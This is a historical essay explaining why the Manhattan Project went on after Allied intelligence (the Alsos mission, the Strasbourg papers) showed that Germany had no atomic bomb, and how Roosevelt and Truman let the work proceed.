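# Why the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat disappeared

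## What was the Manhattan Project built to do?

The Manhattan Project was the Second World War programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States led it, Britain and Canada took part, and from 1942 the US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves. It began largely because scientists and officials feared that Germany would get such a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, but the work continued. Ten weeks after the surrender, the project tested a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and in August American aircraft dropped two more on the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

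The people who started the Manhattan Project gave two reasons for building the bomb in their papers from 1941 and 1942. Only one of these reasons depended on a German rival, which helps explain why the project continued after the German threat disappeared.

### Two materials and two designs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered fission in December 1938 while bombarding uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles of the nucleus. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases energy and usually about two more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In a small lump of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the reaction to last. Above a certain size, called the critical mass, the reaction multiplies and the lump explodes. Natural uranium cannot explode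 this way because fewer than one atom in a hundred is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) that can sustain the explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using a very small difference in weight. When uranium-238 captures a neutron inside a reactor, it turns into plutonium, a new element that also works in a bomb and that chemists can extract from the surrounding uranium.

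The simpler of the two designs is the gun-type bomb. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described a short gun inside the bomb that fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. This design does not work with plutonium, which emits stray neutrons that would start the reaction before the pieces had fully come together, causing the bomb to fizzle. The implosion bomb instead surrounds a small sphere of plutonium with a much larger sphere of high explosive. The explosive compresses the plutonium, and because denser material has a smaller critical mass, the sphere then exceeds it and explodes. Implosion was much harder to engineer, and the project tested it before using it on Nagasaki, but used the gun-type bomb on Hiroshima without a full test.

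### Sites and chain of command

The project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010). Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated uranium-235. Groves counted about 79,000 construction workers and operators there in April 1945, and at the end of the war the site was using a seventh of all the electric power produced in the country. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. They grew out of research at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, where the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi and his team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942. Los Alamos, a laboratory on an isolated mesa in New Mexico, designed and assembled the bombs under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

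President Franklin Roosevelt had final authority over the project. Five men set broad policy under him: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army chief of staff General George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which reported directly to Roosevelt, and Conant was his deputy. From September 1942 a Military Policy Committee supervised the programme. Bush chaired it, and its members included one general and one admiral. Groves was its executive officer, and Oppenheimer worked under Groves.

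### The fear of a German bomb

Physicists who had fled Europe raised the alarm first. In August 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to Roosevelt warning that uranium might yield "extremely powerful bombs" and that Germany was probably working on them. According to Gosling, Szilard and his fellow Hungarians Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner felt responsible for warning Americans that Germany might build a bomb first and that Hitler would be quite willing to use it. Roosevelt set up a committee that October. It moved slowly, and its first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000.

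The fear of a German bomb was reasonable given what people knew at the time. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany still had eminent physicists, and since the spring of 1940 a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been working on uranium. The British MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists the government had asked to judge whether a bomb was possible, noted that Germany had gone to great trouble to secure heavy water, which is useful in reactors. The committee added that its own approach to a bomb would probably occur to "any capable physicist".

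The Allies inferred all of this from what Germany could do, and had no reliable information about what it was doing. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, dated 9 March 1942, Bush (1942) wrote that the country might be in a race, but that he had no indication of how the enemy programme stood and had taken "no definite steps toward finding out". That admission is curious if the race was his only concern, though he may have thought that the answer would not change what he had to do. The United States committed itself to large-scale production that year without knowing how far Germany had progressed. The Allies did not get good information on this until late 1944, when the Alsos mission, their intelligence team in Europe, reached German laboratories and papers.

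### A weapon that might decide the war

Bush had earlier given Roosevelt a different reason. In the first half of 1941 he asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work. Its May report disappointed him because he wanted evidence that the research would be useful if the United States entered the war soon, and the reviewers thought a bomb was possible but certainly not before 1945. The MAUD Committee's findings, which he received in July, provided that evidence. The British scientists described a bomb containing about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT, and they expected the material for the first one to be ready by the end of 1943. They judged the bomb "likely to lead to decisive results in the war".

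On 16 July 1941, before the United States entered the war, Bush wrote to Roosevelt that an atomic bomb would be a thousand times more powerful than existing explosives and that "its use might be determining" (quoted in Bernstein, 1975, *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*). Bush was also asking for support, and Bernstein allows that he may have exaggerated, but he based his case to the president on the bomb's potential to win a war.

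The Academy's next report, of 6 November 1941, made the same kind of case in more detail. The National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that if it would take 500,000 tons of TNT bombs to devastate Germany's military and industrial objectives, one to ten tons of uranium-235 would have the same effect. Germany was a target in that calculation. The report concluded that fission bombs might "determine military superiority" within a few years, and that adequate care for national defence seemed to demand urgent work on them. Readers could agree with that conclusion whether or not they were worried about a German bomb.

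Bush's letter to Roosevelt in March 1942 gave two reasons for pursuing the bomb, starting with its promise as a weapon. The bomb now looked more powerful than he had thought, it would need less material, and its production seemed more certain. He mentioned a possible race with Germany only after that. Roosevelt answered two days later that the work should go forward with due regard to time, which was "very much of the essence". He did not explain whether he was thinking of a German bomb, the length of the war, or both.

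Officials were sincere in citing the German threat. Conant had wanted to shelve the uranium project until after the war. He changed his mind in September 1941, when colleagues showed him plans for a definite and highly effective weapon. He told them that if anyone was going to make it, "we must do it first", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014). His reply shows that the two reasons for building the bomb were closely linked. A German bomb was frightening because it might decide the war, and an American bomb was attractive for the same reason. Someone who came to believe in the weapon's power because they feared Hitler would still believe in it after he was gone.

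In the summer of 1941, the MAUD Committee argued that even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, the effort would not be wasted unless the world disarmed completely. No country, it reasoned, would want to be without "a weapon of such decisive possibilities". The committee named no particular enemy in this argument, which would still apply after Germany's defeat.

Scientists and officials weighed these reasons differently. Most of the émigré scientists felt the work was justified by the danger that Hitler alone would have the bomb. Officials shared that worry and also wanted the weapon for its own sake. The officials had more say. When Bush took over the uranium work in 1940, he barred foreign-born scientists from the committee that directed it, for security, though Fermi later joined as head of theoretical studies. Once Groves was in charge, he aimed throughout to produce a bomb in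 time for the current war. When he courted the chemical company DuPont in the autumn of 1942, he appealed to its patriotism and told its managers that success could affect the war's outcome. Roosevelt's views are harder to establish because he wrote little down. Bernstein argues that Roosevelt assumed from the start that the bomb was a legitimate weapon, and came to see it as useful after the war as well, particularly in dealing with the Soviet Union. But he concedes that there is little evidence of exactly what Roosevelt meant to do with it then.

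Nobody can say exactly how much each reason contributed. Fear of Germany probably explains much of the project's speed, and perhaps the willingness to build huge plants around unproven processes, but it does not explain the project's whole purpose. On 23 April 1945, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves stated that purpose without mentioning a German bomb. He wrote that the project would help win "the present war more quickly", save American lives and money, and make the country safer afterwards. He was writing near the end of the project, for a secretary of war about to brief a new president, so his words are weak evidence of what anyone intended in 1942. But they match what Bush had told Roosevelt in July 1941. Germany's defeat ended the race for the bomb, but Japan was still fighting, so the argument for a weapon that might end the war was roughly as strong as before.

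### From Groves's appointment to the surrender of Japan

Most of the dates here are from Gosling, but the entry for 10 August 1945 is from Groves (1945), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September 1942 | The Army puts Groves in charge of the project |
| 23 September 1942 | Stimson creates the Military Policy Committee |
| 25 November 1942 | Groves selects Los Alamos as the site of the bomb laboratory |
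| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale production plants |
| 16 January 1943 | Groves selects Hanford for plutonium production |
| April 1943 | Bomb design begins at Los Alamos |
| June 1943 | Bush and Roosevelt speak briefly of possible use against Japan |
| 19 August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement on joint atomic work |
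| 17 July 1944 | Los Alamos abandons the plutonium gun and turns to implosion |
| 7 August 1944 | Marshall receives a new timetable: a uranium gun-type bomb by 1 August 1945 |
| 19 September 1944 | Roosevelt and Churchill agree at Hyde Park to keep the project secret |
| 27 September 1944 | The first Hanford reactor begins operation |
| Late 1944 | The Alsos mission finds no German bomb programme of consequence |
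| 2 February 1945 | Los Alamos receives its first plutonium from Hanford |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies; Harry Truman becomes president |
| 25 April 1945 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the project |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 31 May 1945 | The Interim Committee, which advises on use of the bomb, discusses an attack without warning |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb |
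| 17 July 1945 | The Potsdam conference of Truman, Churchill and Stalin opens |
| 24 July 1945 | Truman tells Stalin that the United States has a powerful new weapon |
| 25 July 1945 | The Army Air Forces receive the order to attack Japan with atomic bombs |
| 6 August 1945 | The gun-type bomb destroys Hiroshima |
| 8 August 1945 | The Soviet Union declares war on Japan |
| 9 August 1945 | The implosion bomb strikes Nagasaki |
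| 10 August 1945 | Groves reports that a third bomb may be ready by 17 or 18 August |
| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |

At the end of 1944 the project had no bomb and not enough material to make one. Spending had reached $100 million a month by the middle of that year. At Oak Ridge the electromagnetic plant, which used magnets to separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones, was running below its design output. The gaseous diffusion plant, which was to do the same by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, was still being tested for leaks. The first reactor at Hanford had shut down within two days of starting because a fission product absorbed the neutrons needed to sustain the reaction. Engineers solved the problem by loading more uranium, and the first batch of irradiated metal came out on Christmas Day. Field tests had given Los Alamos some confidence in the gun-type bomb,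 but implosion was still uncertain, and without it the plutonium from Hanford would be of no use in the war. The August timetable still held. Groves and Marshall had acknowledged when they reviewed it that Germany might surrender before the first bomb was ready.

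## When did the Allies learn that Germany had no bomb?

The Allies learned gradually that Germany had no bomb. British scientists and intelligence officers had largely stopped expecting one by the summer of 1943. The Manhattan Project's American leaders got strong evidence in late November 1944, when the Alsos mission seized a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, and they ruled out the remaining possibilities in April 1945. The historian Alex Wellerstein also describes a gradual change in an article quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Groves controlled who saw the intelligence, so a general in Washington and a physicist in New Mexico could hold different beliefs about Germany at the same time.

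### British reassurance and American alarm

Britain began watching German physicists in 1940. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that the MAUD Committee listed the scientists whom a German bomb project would need, including Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear theorist. British scientists obtained German journals through neutral countries and searched university course lists for these men's classes. A serious bomb project would probably have taken them away from their ordinary work.

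Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, studied German publications for the first few years of the war. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that he later recalled finding "no crash program" and no large project that needed many scientists. He wrote that his findings were, on the whole, reassuring. In August 1942 he and Klaus Fuchs, a colleague on the British project, surveyed about six months of German papers and thought the relevant ones mostly dealt with minor matters.

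By the summer of 1943 the British were convinced that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994). It says that they made no great effort to tell the Manhattan Project's scientists, and that the Americans did not accept what they did say. It also suggests that Britain might have ended the project that summer by insisting. That probably goes too far, since American officials also wanted the bomb to win the war. The British case also rested mostly on an absence of evidence. Germany had captured Europe's largest stock of uranium oxide in Belgium in 1940 and was trying to increase heavy water output at a plant in occupied Norway. Houghton writes that the British spent the rest of the war looking for a link between these materials, German scientists and a large industrial effort.

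The Americans were more alarmed. In 1943 the project's scientific leaders generally believed that Germany was well ahead. Groves worried most about plutonium, which would take a smaller industrial effort than separating uranium-235. He expected the Germans to save more time by ignoring safety and exposing Jews to the radiation. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr probably added to the alarm when he reached the United States in December 1943. Heisenberg had visited him in Copenhagen in 1941, and Bohr wrote after the war that he had come away with the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. Houghton thinks Bohr told Major Robert Furman, who ran foreign intelligence for Groves, the same thing.

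German journals could not settle whether Germany had a serious bomb project, because anyone hiding one would have wanted the journals to look harmless. On 4 March 1944 Oppenheimer wrote to Furman about a paper on uranium-238 that two of Heisenberg's co-workers had published in a German journal. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans had missed something decisive for the whole American programme, but Oppenheimer warned that the ignorance might be "feigned". Fuchs had raised the same possibility about another German paper, probably in late 1941.

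### Alsos in Italy, France and the Netherlands

John Lansdale, Groves's security chief, decided in mid-1943 that the only way to be reasonably sure whether Germany had a bomb was to send investigators in close behind the front line. The Army's head of intelligence proposed this to Marshall on 25 September, and the Alsos mission followed. Its commander was Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who had investigated suspected Soviet espionage in California. To hide their interest in uranium, the planners told the mission to investigate all enemy military science. Of its first four scientists, only James Fisk knew the mission's main purpose.

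The mission's first campaign, in southern Italy in the winter of 1943–44, produced little. The Allied advance stalled short of Rome, where the physicists most likely to know about German work, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, were living. Fisk had to rely on people with second-hand information, and in February 1944 he described the evidence as "indirect and for the most part negative". Alsos reached Amaldi and Wick after Rome fell in June. The two men suspected that Germany would need at least ten years to build a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014). But neither had worked on atomic research for the Germans, so this was only an informed opinion.

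Allen Dulles, an American intelligence officer in Switzerland, had a better source in Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist who had known Heisenberg for more than twenty years. In the spring of 1944 Scherrer told him that bombing had damaged several German institutes and that the physicists were moving to the countryside. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest collaborators, had reportedly gone to Strasbourg. Others were building a laboratory near Hechingen, in south-western Germany. The report gave Alsos places to search, but it was less useful for judging German progress, because the scientists might have moved whether their project was failing or succeeding.

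The Army formed a larger Alsos mission for western Europe in April 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist at the University of Michigan, led its scientists. He knew many German physicists personally, and he had not worked on the bomb, so he could not reveal its secrets if captured.

Pash entered Paris with the first Allied troops on 25 August and found the French nuclear physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie in his laboratory. German scientists had used the laboratory's cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles, during the occupation. Joliot-Curie believed that they had made little progress towards using atomic energy, and he named several of them, though many on the American side did not entirely trust him. More worrying news came in September, when the team learned at a Belgian mining company's office in Antwerp that over 1,000 tons of uranium had gone to Germany. At Eindhoven, in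 the Netherlands, the team questioned Dutch scientists at the electrical company Philips. Information from Paris and Eindhoven pointed to the University of Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists and ordered new equipment for nuclear research.

### The Strasbourg papers

The Alsos team joined the troops in Strasbourg on 25 November 1944. They found the nuclear laboratory on the grounds of the city's hospital, where the physicists were pretending to be medical staff. Weizsäcker had fled but left papers in his office. The material Goudsmit collected in the city included correspondence with Heisenberg. Goudsmit and a colleague, Fred Wardenburg, read the material by candlelight while German guns shelled the city.

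According to HistoryNet, Goudsmit learned from the files that the Germans had not begun to separate uranium-235 and had started work on a reactor but never achieved a chain reaction. This ruled out an early bomb, because they had no source of uranium-235 or plutonium. The Manhattan Project took 26 months to get from Fermi's first chain reaction to the first delivery of Hanford plutonium to Los Alamos. At that pace, even if the Germans had achieved a chain reaction the day after Goudsmit read the papers, they would not have had a comparable supply of plutonium until early 1947.

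Goudsmit was struck by the small scale of the German work as much as by its early stage. He later wrote of the "pitiful smallness of the whole enterprise". The Germans were about as far along as the Americans had been in 1940. A bomb would have required factories like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford, but the correspondence Goudsmit was reading came from a research project that had never reached production. He concluded that the Germans did not have a bomb and would not get one soon.

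Historians have since disputed another of Goudsmit's conclusions, that the Germans failed partly because Heisenberg never fully grasped the physics of the bomb. Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German effort was a weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. Whatever the Germans intended or understood, Goudsmit was right about how far they had got, which was what Groves mainly needed to know.

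### Groves's judgement and the remaining doubts

Groves accepted the finding cautiously. On 16 March 1945 he wrote to Major General Clayton Bissell, the head of Army intelligence, that the Strasbourg results were the most complete and factual information so far on the German effort. He said the information "tends to confirm our conclusion that the Germans are now behind us". The phrase "our conclusion" suggests he already held this view before Strasbourg, which fits the Federation of American Scientists' dating of American conviction to the summer of 1944. But "behind us" is a weaker claim than Goudsmit's. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal*, Goudsmit called the Strasbourg papers "irrefutable documentary evidence", but that was years later, when he also knew everything Alsos had found after Strasbourg.

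Groves had reasons to be careful. Alsos had not yet reached Heisenberg's laboratory, or that of a separate reactor group under the physicist Kurt Diebner. Nobody had found the uranium the Germans had taken from Belgium. A university physicist also might not have known about a secret factory. In December 1944, the German army surprised the Allies with a large attack in the Ardennes, the Battle of the Bulge. After this intelligence failure, Allied officers doubted the Alsos findings too. When a V-2 rocket caused an unusually destructive explosion near Antwerp, Wardenburg had to confirm that it had not been a small nuclear blast.

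Gerard Kuiper, a Dutch-born astronomer serving with Alsos, was still worried the following spring. On 13 March 1945 he wrote to the American engineer Frederick Terman about US senators who thought the war would be over within days. Kuiper thought it wiser to worry about the chance of still losing "if certain high explosives are developed in time". He added that this possibility might be one reason the Germans were not giving in. The Rider Institute's *Allied Belief in the Reality of German Nuclear Weapons* reprints this passage in a compilation arguing that Germany did have a bomb. The passage is poor evidence of a German bomb, because Kuiper described a fear and reported no discovery. But it shows that at least one member of the mission did not think the evidence from Strasbourg had settled the matter.

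Preston (2017) argues that the Allies learned there was no threat only shortly before Germany surrendered. That is fair if knowing means having searched every important site, but misleading about what Groves expected, since he had written by mid-March that the Germans were behind. Houghton also concludes that American intelligence had discovered in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time to affect the war.

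### Haigerloch and Hechingen

Alsos closed most of the gaps in Allied knowledge in April 1945. At Stadtilm, in central Germany, its teams found documents on the nuclear work, reactor parts and eight tons of uranium oxide. On 17 April another team reached a plant near Stassfurt and found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore, most of the missing Belgian supply. Groves told Marshall in a memorandum that while the enemy still had this ore hidden, "we could not be sure" that Germany was not preparing to use atomic weapons, and that its capture seemed to remove any possibility of a German atomic bomb in the war. He did not treat the matter as settled until the Allies had most of Europe's available uranium.

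Troops working with Alsos occupied Haigerloch, in south-west Germany, on 22 April. They hurried to get there before the French army because Groves wanted the research in American hands. He was also trying to keep German uranium and scientists from the Soviets. In a cellar, the troops found the experimental reactor that Heisenberg's team had moved from Berlin. They dug up 1.5 tons of uranium and three drums of heavy water from a field, and recovered a sealed drum of documents from a cesspool. At nearby Hechingen they captured 25 scientists, including Weizsäcker. They captured Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of fission, at Tailfingen, and Pash found Heisenberg at his home in Bavaria on 2 May.

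The equipment confirmed what Goudsmit had read in Strasbourg. Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the spring of 1945, used only about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, according to Popp and colleagues. The Manhattan Project's heavy-water reactor, started in May 1944, used about 6,300 kilograms and was still too weak to produce plutonium efficiently. The Germans never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.

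The captured scientists provided further confirmation, but too late to affect any decision about the bomb. British intelligence held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. The New York Review of Books printed parts of the transcripts from August 1945, when the scientists heard about Hiroshima. Heisenberg at first did not believe the weapon had anything to do with uranium. Hahn said he had not thought such a bomb would be possible for another twenty years.

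### Who heard the news

News of the Strasbourg finding reached only a few people at first. On 8 January 1945 W. A. Shurcliff and Paul Fine sent a brief appraisal of the German work and the Strasbourg mission to Furman, who handled atomic intelligence for Groves, so a few analysts knew of the finding within about six weeks. Groves gave Bissell his judgement in March and wrote to Marshall about the uranium ore in April. It is less clear when Marshall, Stimson and Roosevelt first heard about Strasbourg. Houghton credits Groves's intelligence organisation with convincing American scientific, military and political leaders that there would be no German bomb, but that does not establish what each man knew in December 1944.

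It is also hard to establish how far Groves kept the news from Los Alamos. He generally told people only what they needed to know, and he does not seem to have announced it to the laboratory. Oppenheimer was better placed than most to know, because he had been advising Furman on German physics since September 1943. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, heard before the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up. Others may have heard the same from British colleagues. Anyone who had not heard could reasonably have believed until Germany surrendered that it was still trying to build a bomb.

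Many of the scientists had joined the project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first. Furman later said that the whole project "was built on fear" of a German bomb, and that the refugees from Germany felt this especially, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Strasbourg finding therefore bore directly on whether the scientists still had a reason to continue, but Groves decided who should see the intelligence, and his job was to finish the weapon.

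Goudsmit recalled telling an American officer that it was wonderful the Germans had no atomic bomb, because the United States would not have to use its own. The officer answered that if the country had such a weapon, it was going to use it. The exchange is best known from Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a history of the atomic scientists first published in German in 1956. That was more than ten years after the conversation, so the exact words are uncertain. But the officer's answer fits the purpose Groves set out in April 1945, which was to win the war sooner.

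### How real was the threat?

Using the Manhattan Project's costs, staffing and timetable as a guide, Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium-235 bomb, because the separation plants would have needed too much money, labour and electricity and would have been very vulnerable to bombing. A few plutonium bombs might have been possible if Germany had started a determined, coordinated effort by about the middle of 1940, but it never did. No German physicist produced anything like the 1940 memorandum in which Peierls and Otto Frisch explained how a uranium bomb could work, so officials had no basis for deciding to build one. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear work during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues also think Allied scientists could have inferred a good deal from the roughly 500 papers on nuclear physics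 and cosmic rays that German journals published during the war, though they accept that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated this as proof. Their assessment relies on records that nobody in Washington had in 1942, so it does not show that the original fear was unreasonable, but it does suggest that the Americans could have become less afraid before Alsos reached France. Popp and colleagues doubt that this would have stopped the project by 1944, because of its cost and momentum.

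### Certainty at four dates

The grades below are for officials with access to the intelligence and concern whether Germany could use an atomic bomb before the war in Europe ended. The evidence improved most at Strasbourg, more than seven months before the Trinity test.

| Date | Confidence that Germany could not | Main evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1944 | Fairly high in Britain, moderate in the United States | German journals, reports from Switzerland, interviews in Italy | The journals might be a deception, and Alsos had not reached a German laboratory |
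| December 1944 | High | The Strasbourg papers: no uranium separation and no chain reaction | Heisenberg's and Diebner's laboratories, the Belgian uranium, a possible hidden plant |
| March 1945 | High, and slightly firmer | Still no sign of a production plant | The same sites and uranium, along with occasional rumours |
| May 1945 | Practically certain | Most of the ore, the Haigerloch reactor and the leading scientists in Allied hands | None that affected the war |

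## Why did no one in government stop it?

Roosevelt could have ordered the Manhattan Project stopped, and so could Truman after he became president in April 1945. Each met Stimson and Groves to discuss the bomb after the Strasbourg papers had shown that a German one was very unlikely. As far as the surviving accounts show, nobody at either meeting asked whether the work should continue. The officials who briefed the presidents wanted to finish it. Some members of Congress questioned the cost, but few of them knew that the money was for a bomb.

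### Who could have stopped it

Nobody had the job of asking whether the country still needed the project. Groves formally worked under Roosevelt's five-man policy group and the Military Policy Committee, which made most of the key decisions until 1943. He then gradually took over their work, as Anders found in *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (1988). He decided plant construction matters that might have belonged to the Military Policy Committee, took charge of intelligence, and went directly to Stimson or Marshall whenever he saw fit. Roosevelt headed the policy group in name but never took part in its proceedings. Groves also wrote the progress reports for the president.

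The project had little oversight from the start. In 1942 Roosevelt approved it on Bush's recommendation, apparently without consulting anyone outside the programme. Wellerstein argues that if more people had taken part in that decision, they could easily have delayed or avoided the project. Because so few people were involved, few were in a position to reopen the decision two years later.

Bush and Conant were probably the best placed to stop the project. On 30 September 1944 they sent Stimson a memo warning him about hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and the danger of a global arms race (summarised in Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*). They proposed international exchange of information, with inspection. They took the bomb's completion for granted and were thinking about how to live with it after the war.

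Under the Quebec Agreement, Britain and the United States could not use the bomb against another country without each other's consent. Churchill could therefore have objected to dropping it, but the agreement gave him no power to close the American plants.

### Roosevelt, 30 December 1944

Stimson and Groves saw Roosevelt at the White House five weeks after Alsos entered Strasbourg. They got the appointment because of a dispute with Britain, which appeared to have passed atomic information to France, contrary to its agreements with the United States. The meeting lasted a little over thirty minutes.

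Groves took two progress reports with him. He had written the first almost five months earlier, on 7 August, but Roosevelt had not yet seen it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved it, and the delay had not held up the work. In the second report, dated the day of the meeting, Groves forecast that the first gun-type bomb would be ready in about eight months and would explode with the force of 10,000 tons of TNT. He now expected very little of implosion. The first implosion bomb might have the force of only 500 tons of TNT, with later ones improving by about 1,000 tons at a time.

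These forecasts gave Roosevelt a reason unrelated to Germany to ask about cutting back. Hanford took about a fifth of the project's budget, according to Wellerstein, and Groves was now telling the president that its plutonium would at first make a bomb one-twentieth as powerful as the uranium bomb. (The plutonium device tested at Trinity exploded with roughly forty times the force Groves predicted.) There is no sign that Roosevelt asked whether Hanford was still worth running.

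The conversation moved from the French dispute to ore reserves, Soviet espionage and the prospects for using the bomb in combat. Anders does not list the German programme among the topics. Groves kept only a brief record of the meeting, so someone may have mentioned it. But if he had presented the Strasbourg finding as a reason to reconsider the project, he would probably have written that down. Roosevelt was exhausted after his fourth election campaign, and was also dealing with the future of Eastern Europe, worsening relations with the Soviet Union and the failing Chinese war effort. He approved both reports.

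Historians disagree about whether Groves showed the president the August report. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, in their official history *The New World*, doubted that he would have used a report that old. Anders relies on Groves's memorandum, which names the report, and on a note confirming it that Groves wrote in the memorandum's margin in 1959.

### Truman, 25 April 1945

Truman knew almost nothing about the project when he became president on 12 April. Twelve days later, Stimson asked him for a meeting about "a highly secret matter" that had a bearing on foreign relations (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). They met the next day for 45 minutes. Stimson spoke to Truman alone for the first 10 or 15 minutes, mainly about controlling atomic energy after the war. Groves, who had entered by a back door to avoid reporters, then joined them.

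Stimson began the shorter of two memos Truman received, *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), by predicting that within four months the United States would "in all probability" have completed the most terrible weapon in history. He treated completion as settled and went on to the problems that would follow. The historian Kuznick notes that Truman, in his 1955 memoirs, recalled Stimson gravely expressing uncertainty about whether the country should ever use the bomb. If Truman remembered correctly, Stimson questioned using the weapon but did not propose that the country stop making it.

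In the memo Truman received, Groves wrote that there no longer seemed to be "any possibility that Germany could use an atomic bomb in this war" and that, as far as anyone knew, Japan had no prospect of developing one. This might have prompted a president to ask why the work was continuing. But the memo was more than twenty pages long, and the passage came in the thirteenth of its sixteen sections, under the heading of foreign activities. Groves drew no conclusion from it about the project's future. He had already written, in the plan of operations, that the target was Japan and always had been.

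Truman may not have taken in that passage. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much unfamiliar material in 45 minutes. More than a decade later, Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. Stimson replied that they could not make it more concise because the project was so big.

Groves later described Truman's role as "one of noninterference", meaning that the president should avoid upsetting existing plans. This description favors Groves, since the plans were his, and he published it long after the event, but several historians have reached a similar view. Burr quotes Robert S. Norris, Groves's biographer, who called Truman's decision to use the bomb "a decision not to override previous plans", and Bernstein, who thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb should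 be used. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin disagree, arguing that Truman made a real decision by choosing between different forms of diplomacy and warfare.

Historians argue about the decision to drop the bomb. There is less to argue about over finishing it, because no one seems to have offered Truman an alternative. There is no signed presidential order even for the bombing. According to Malloy's *Four Days in May*, the closest thing to one was the 25 July directive from the Army's acting chief of staff to the commander of the bombers, which Stimson approved. Truman could intervene when he wanted to. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing.

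### How two presidents approved the Trinity test

Anders, a historian at the US Department of Energy, studied these meetings because of a mistake in testimony to Congress. In 1987 Donald Ofte, a department manager, told a House committee that presidents had approved every American nuclear test, and that Roosevelt had approved the first. Someone pointed out that Roosevelt had died months before that test, so the department asked its historians who had actually approved it.

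Anders could not find any document in which either president plainly authorised the test. Groves kept a small headquarters with no secretariat and gave many instructions orally. Anders did find a line in the August 1944 report where Groves wrote that it would "probably be desirable" to test an implosion bomb at full scale before using one in combat. Roosevelt approved the report on 30 December, so in Anders's view he formally approved the test, although he and Groves probably never discussed it. Truman's approval is harder to document. He learned from the April memo that an implosion bomb should be ready for testing in early July, and he did not object. Anders also cites Truman's memoirs, and thinks it "almost inconceivable" that a new president with so many questions would not have discussed the test.

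The documents show that Roosevelt and Truman both had a chance to object to the test and that neither did. Calling this approval is a stretch, particularly for Truman, but it was enough for people who wanted the project to continue. The work would go on unless a president intervened, and nobody had written a paper asking either of them to do so.

### Money, workers and material

The project's spending and workforce were shrinking in its last months, although some accounts describe it as speeding up. Norris posted the monthly figures from *The New World* in a comment on Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013). Monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. It averaged $78 million in 1944 and $59 million from January to July 1945. The number of workers peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Building the plants took far more people than running them, and at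 Hanford construction was essentially complete by April 1945, when about 6,500 people operated the site. Turnover was so high that, by Wellerstein's estimate, some 485,000 people had worked on the project by the end of the war.

The output of bomb material did speed up. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) reconstructs it from declassified graphs, and the table shows it alongside the spending figures. One unit of uranium is the 64 kilograms of enriched metal in the Hiroshima bomb, and one unit of plutonium is the 6.2 kilograms in a Nagasaki-type core.

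| Month | Spent in the month ($ million) | Spent to date ($ million) | Uranium shipped to Los Alamos, in bombs | Plutonium separated at Hanford, in bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1944 | 82 | 1,226 | 0.08 | 0 |
| March 1945 | 60 | 1,493 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| May 1945 | 69 | 1,609 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
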